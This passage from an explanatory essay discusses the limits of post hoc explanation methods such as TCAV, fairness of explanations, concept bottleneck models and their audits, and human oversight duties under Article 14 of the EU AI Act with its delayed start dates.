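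A lender therefore has to decide whether the notice should show how the model produced the score or what the applicant could usefully correct. TCAV and SpRAy can't determine which the notice should show, but they may help the lender find faults in the credit model before using it to refuse anyone.

### Concepts that fit the majority

A class summary can also hide differences between groups of people. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) describe two loan applicants who differ only in a protected attribute such as race. The model approves both but applies different criteria, counting debt more heavily against one and income more heavily in favour of the other.

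Popoola and Sheppard propose that explanations should not depend on the protected attribute once the relevant features are the same. Let $E(X)$ be the explanation for a person with features $X$, let $X_{\mathrm{rel}}$ be the features that are relevant to the task, and let $A$ be the protected attribute. For any two groups $a$ and $b$, the condition is

$$P\big(E(X)\in\cdot\mid X_{\mathrm{rel}}=x,\,A=a\big)=P\big(E(X)\in\cdot\mid X_{\mathrm{rel}}=x,\,A=b\big).$$

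People first have to agree on which features are relevant. Popoola and Sheppard add that, without assumptions about cause and effect, observed data can't show whether the condition holds.

Their taxonomy lists "conceptual bias" as an issue for methods such as TCAV. This bias can arise if most of the concept pictures come from one population. Suppose a hospital builds a CAV for "irregular pigment" from pictures of light skin. Its class set contains 180 melanomas on light skin, 162 with a positive slope, and 20 on dark skin, 6 with a positive slope. The overall score is $168/200=0.84$, close to the 0.90 for light skin and far from the 0.30 for dark skin.

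The hospital should therefore report a separate score for each group. With only 20 pictures of dark skin, the margin of error is about 0.30, so the score for that group could be as high as 0.60. The score may be low because the network gives less weight to irregular pigment on dark skin, or because the CAV represents only how irregular pigment looks on light skin. To distinguish these causes, the hospital needs to train a second CAV on concept pictures of dark skin and check how well each CAV detects the concept in both groups.

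Popoola and Sheppard say that post hoc methods, which explain a model after training, are "structurally incapable" of certifying that a model applies the same criteria to every group. They cite experiments in which researchers built discriminatory models and kept the discrimination from showing up in explanations from two popular methods, LIME and SHAP. The general argument concerns methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs, so it doesn't apply directly to TCAV, which also uses activations and gradients. TCAV still can't certify fairness, because it tests only a limited list of concepts on a limited set of pictures.

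### Interpretable models as an alternative

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. Kästner and Crook quote her objection that explanation methods "do not provide enough detail to understand what the black box is doing".

Suppose a medical scoring rule gives two points for irregular streaks and one point for a blue-white veil, and refers every patient with three points. A doctor can work out the result for any combination of signs, including one that nobody has seen before. High TCAV scores for both signs would not allow this, because they don't show how the network combines the signs or what else it uses.

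Defenders of post hoc explanation can reply that it finds real faults without explaining everything. Kästner and Crook, who want far more complete explanations, accept that existing methods have had narrow successes. LIME, for example, has helped people judge which of two classifiers is better. Finding the source tag on the horse images was another success, since it gave convincing evidence against the classifier although much of the classifier's behaviour remained unexplained.

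Rudin's objection is strongest when someone wants to approve a model because its explanations look reasonable. It is much weaker when someone uses explanations to search for faults, because an editing test can check each suspected fault. Her alternative is easier to apply to a loan model with ten meaningful features than to photographs, where a table of pixel weights would be no easier to read than a neural network.

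Concept bottleneck models are meant to make image classifiers easier to understand by deriving the class from predicted concepts. A doctor can inspect the predicted clinical signs and correct any that are wrong. But *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes several ways these models can mislead their users.

One problem is leakage, where a concept value also carries other information about the image. Suppose a model should output a number near 1 when it detects streaks. It could learn to output 0.95 if the image also contains a ruler and 0.90 if it doesn't. A doctor would read both values as "streaks present", but the step that derives the diagnosis could use the difference to detect the ruler. Correcting the value by hand could then change the diagnosis for reasons unrelated to streaks.

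The predicted concepts may not come from the right part of the image either. Sinha and Zhang report experiments in which models still predicted a concept after researchers covered the region that contained it. A model might infer a hidden beak from the rest of a bird, for example. This may help it classify the species, but its prediction of a beak would not be evidence that it had detected one in the image.

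The models can also be vulnerable to attacks in which small changes to an image remove or add predicted concepts without changing the final class. A doctor would then see a false explanation for an unchanged diagnosis. Many of the models assume that concepts are independent, which is rarely true of medical signs. Sinha and Zhang compare ten designs by whether they address six such weaknesses, and none addresses all six.

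These weaknesses are compatible with Rudin's argument, since a bottleneck model still contains an opaque network that turns pixels into concepts, but they show that readable concepts need testing. In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) propose such a test for retinal images. Their method changes parts of an image, records how each predicted concept responds, and fits a simpler model to the responses, giving more weight to changes that keep the image close to the original. It then checks whether the concepts depend on the right regions and stay stable when the image changes slightly.

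Mollapour and colleagues compared concepts from MedSAM, a system that outlines structures in medical images, with concepts from a vision-language model. MedSAM's concepts matched the correct places in the image better. The vision-language model did better on some other tests, including the test of whether its blood vessel concept was faithful. The simpler model accounted for about 85% of the variation in MedSAM's responses.

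This last figure shows that the simpler model is a good approximation near the tested images. It doesn't show that a diagnosis depends on the concepts, or that the approximation holds for images from another clinic. An audit like this could reveal that a "lesion" concept responds to camera glare, which would be a good reason to reject an explanation based on that concept. If the concept passes the audit, the hospital still has to test whether the diagnostic network uses it.

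### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design systems that the Act classifies as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively during use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, as quoted in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025). It matters particularly for risks that remain after the developer has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy, robustness and data governance.

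According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people responsible for oversight must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation. They must also remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automatic outputs, and be able to interpret an output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The article gives "the interpretation tools and methods available" as an example of what to take into account when interpreting outputs.

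Article 14 therefore allows explanations but doesn't name TCAV, SpRAy or any other method, or require a summary of how the network treats a class. A class summary could help staff understand a network's limitations, although accuracy figures for different scanners and patient groups may do this better. For a single output, staff would need a local explanation. Kästner and Crook think the article requires detailed knowledge of the whole system's internal workings. Such knowledge would help, but the article doesn't clearly require it, since people can also learn about many limitations from tests.

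Explanations could make oversight worse if they encourage people to trust a faulty network. In the dog-breed study by Adebayo and colleagues, people with no warning about shortcuts did not reject the faulty networks, whichever explanation they saw. A hospital that gives its staff TCAV scores should also tell them which faults the scores can miss.

The duties for high-risk systems, including Article 14, don't apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new start date depends on the type of system:

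- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the fields listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, education and access to essential services;
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of products covered by the laws listed in Annex I.

The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same dates in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) says the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish technical standards on how developers can comply. Those standards may cover explanations more fully than Article 14 does.
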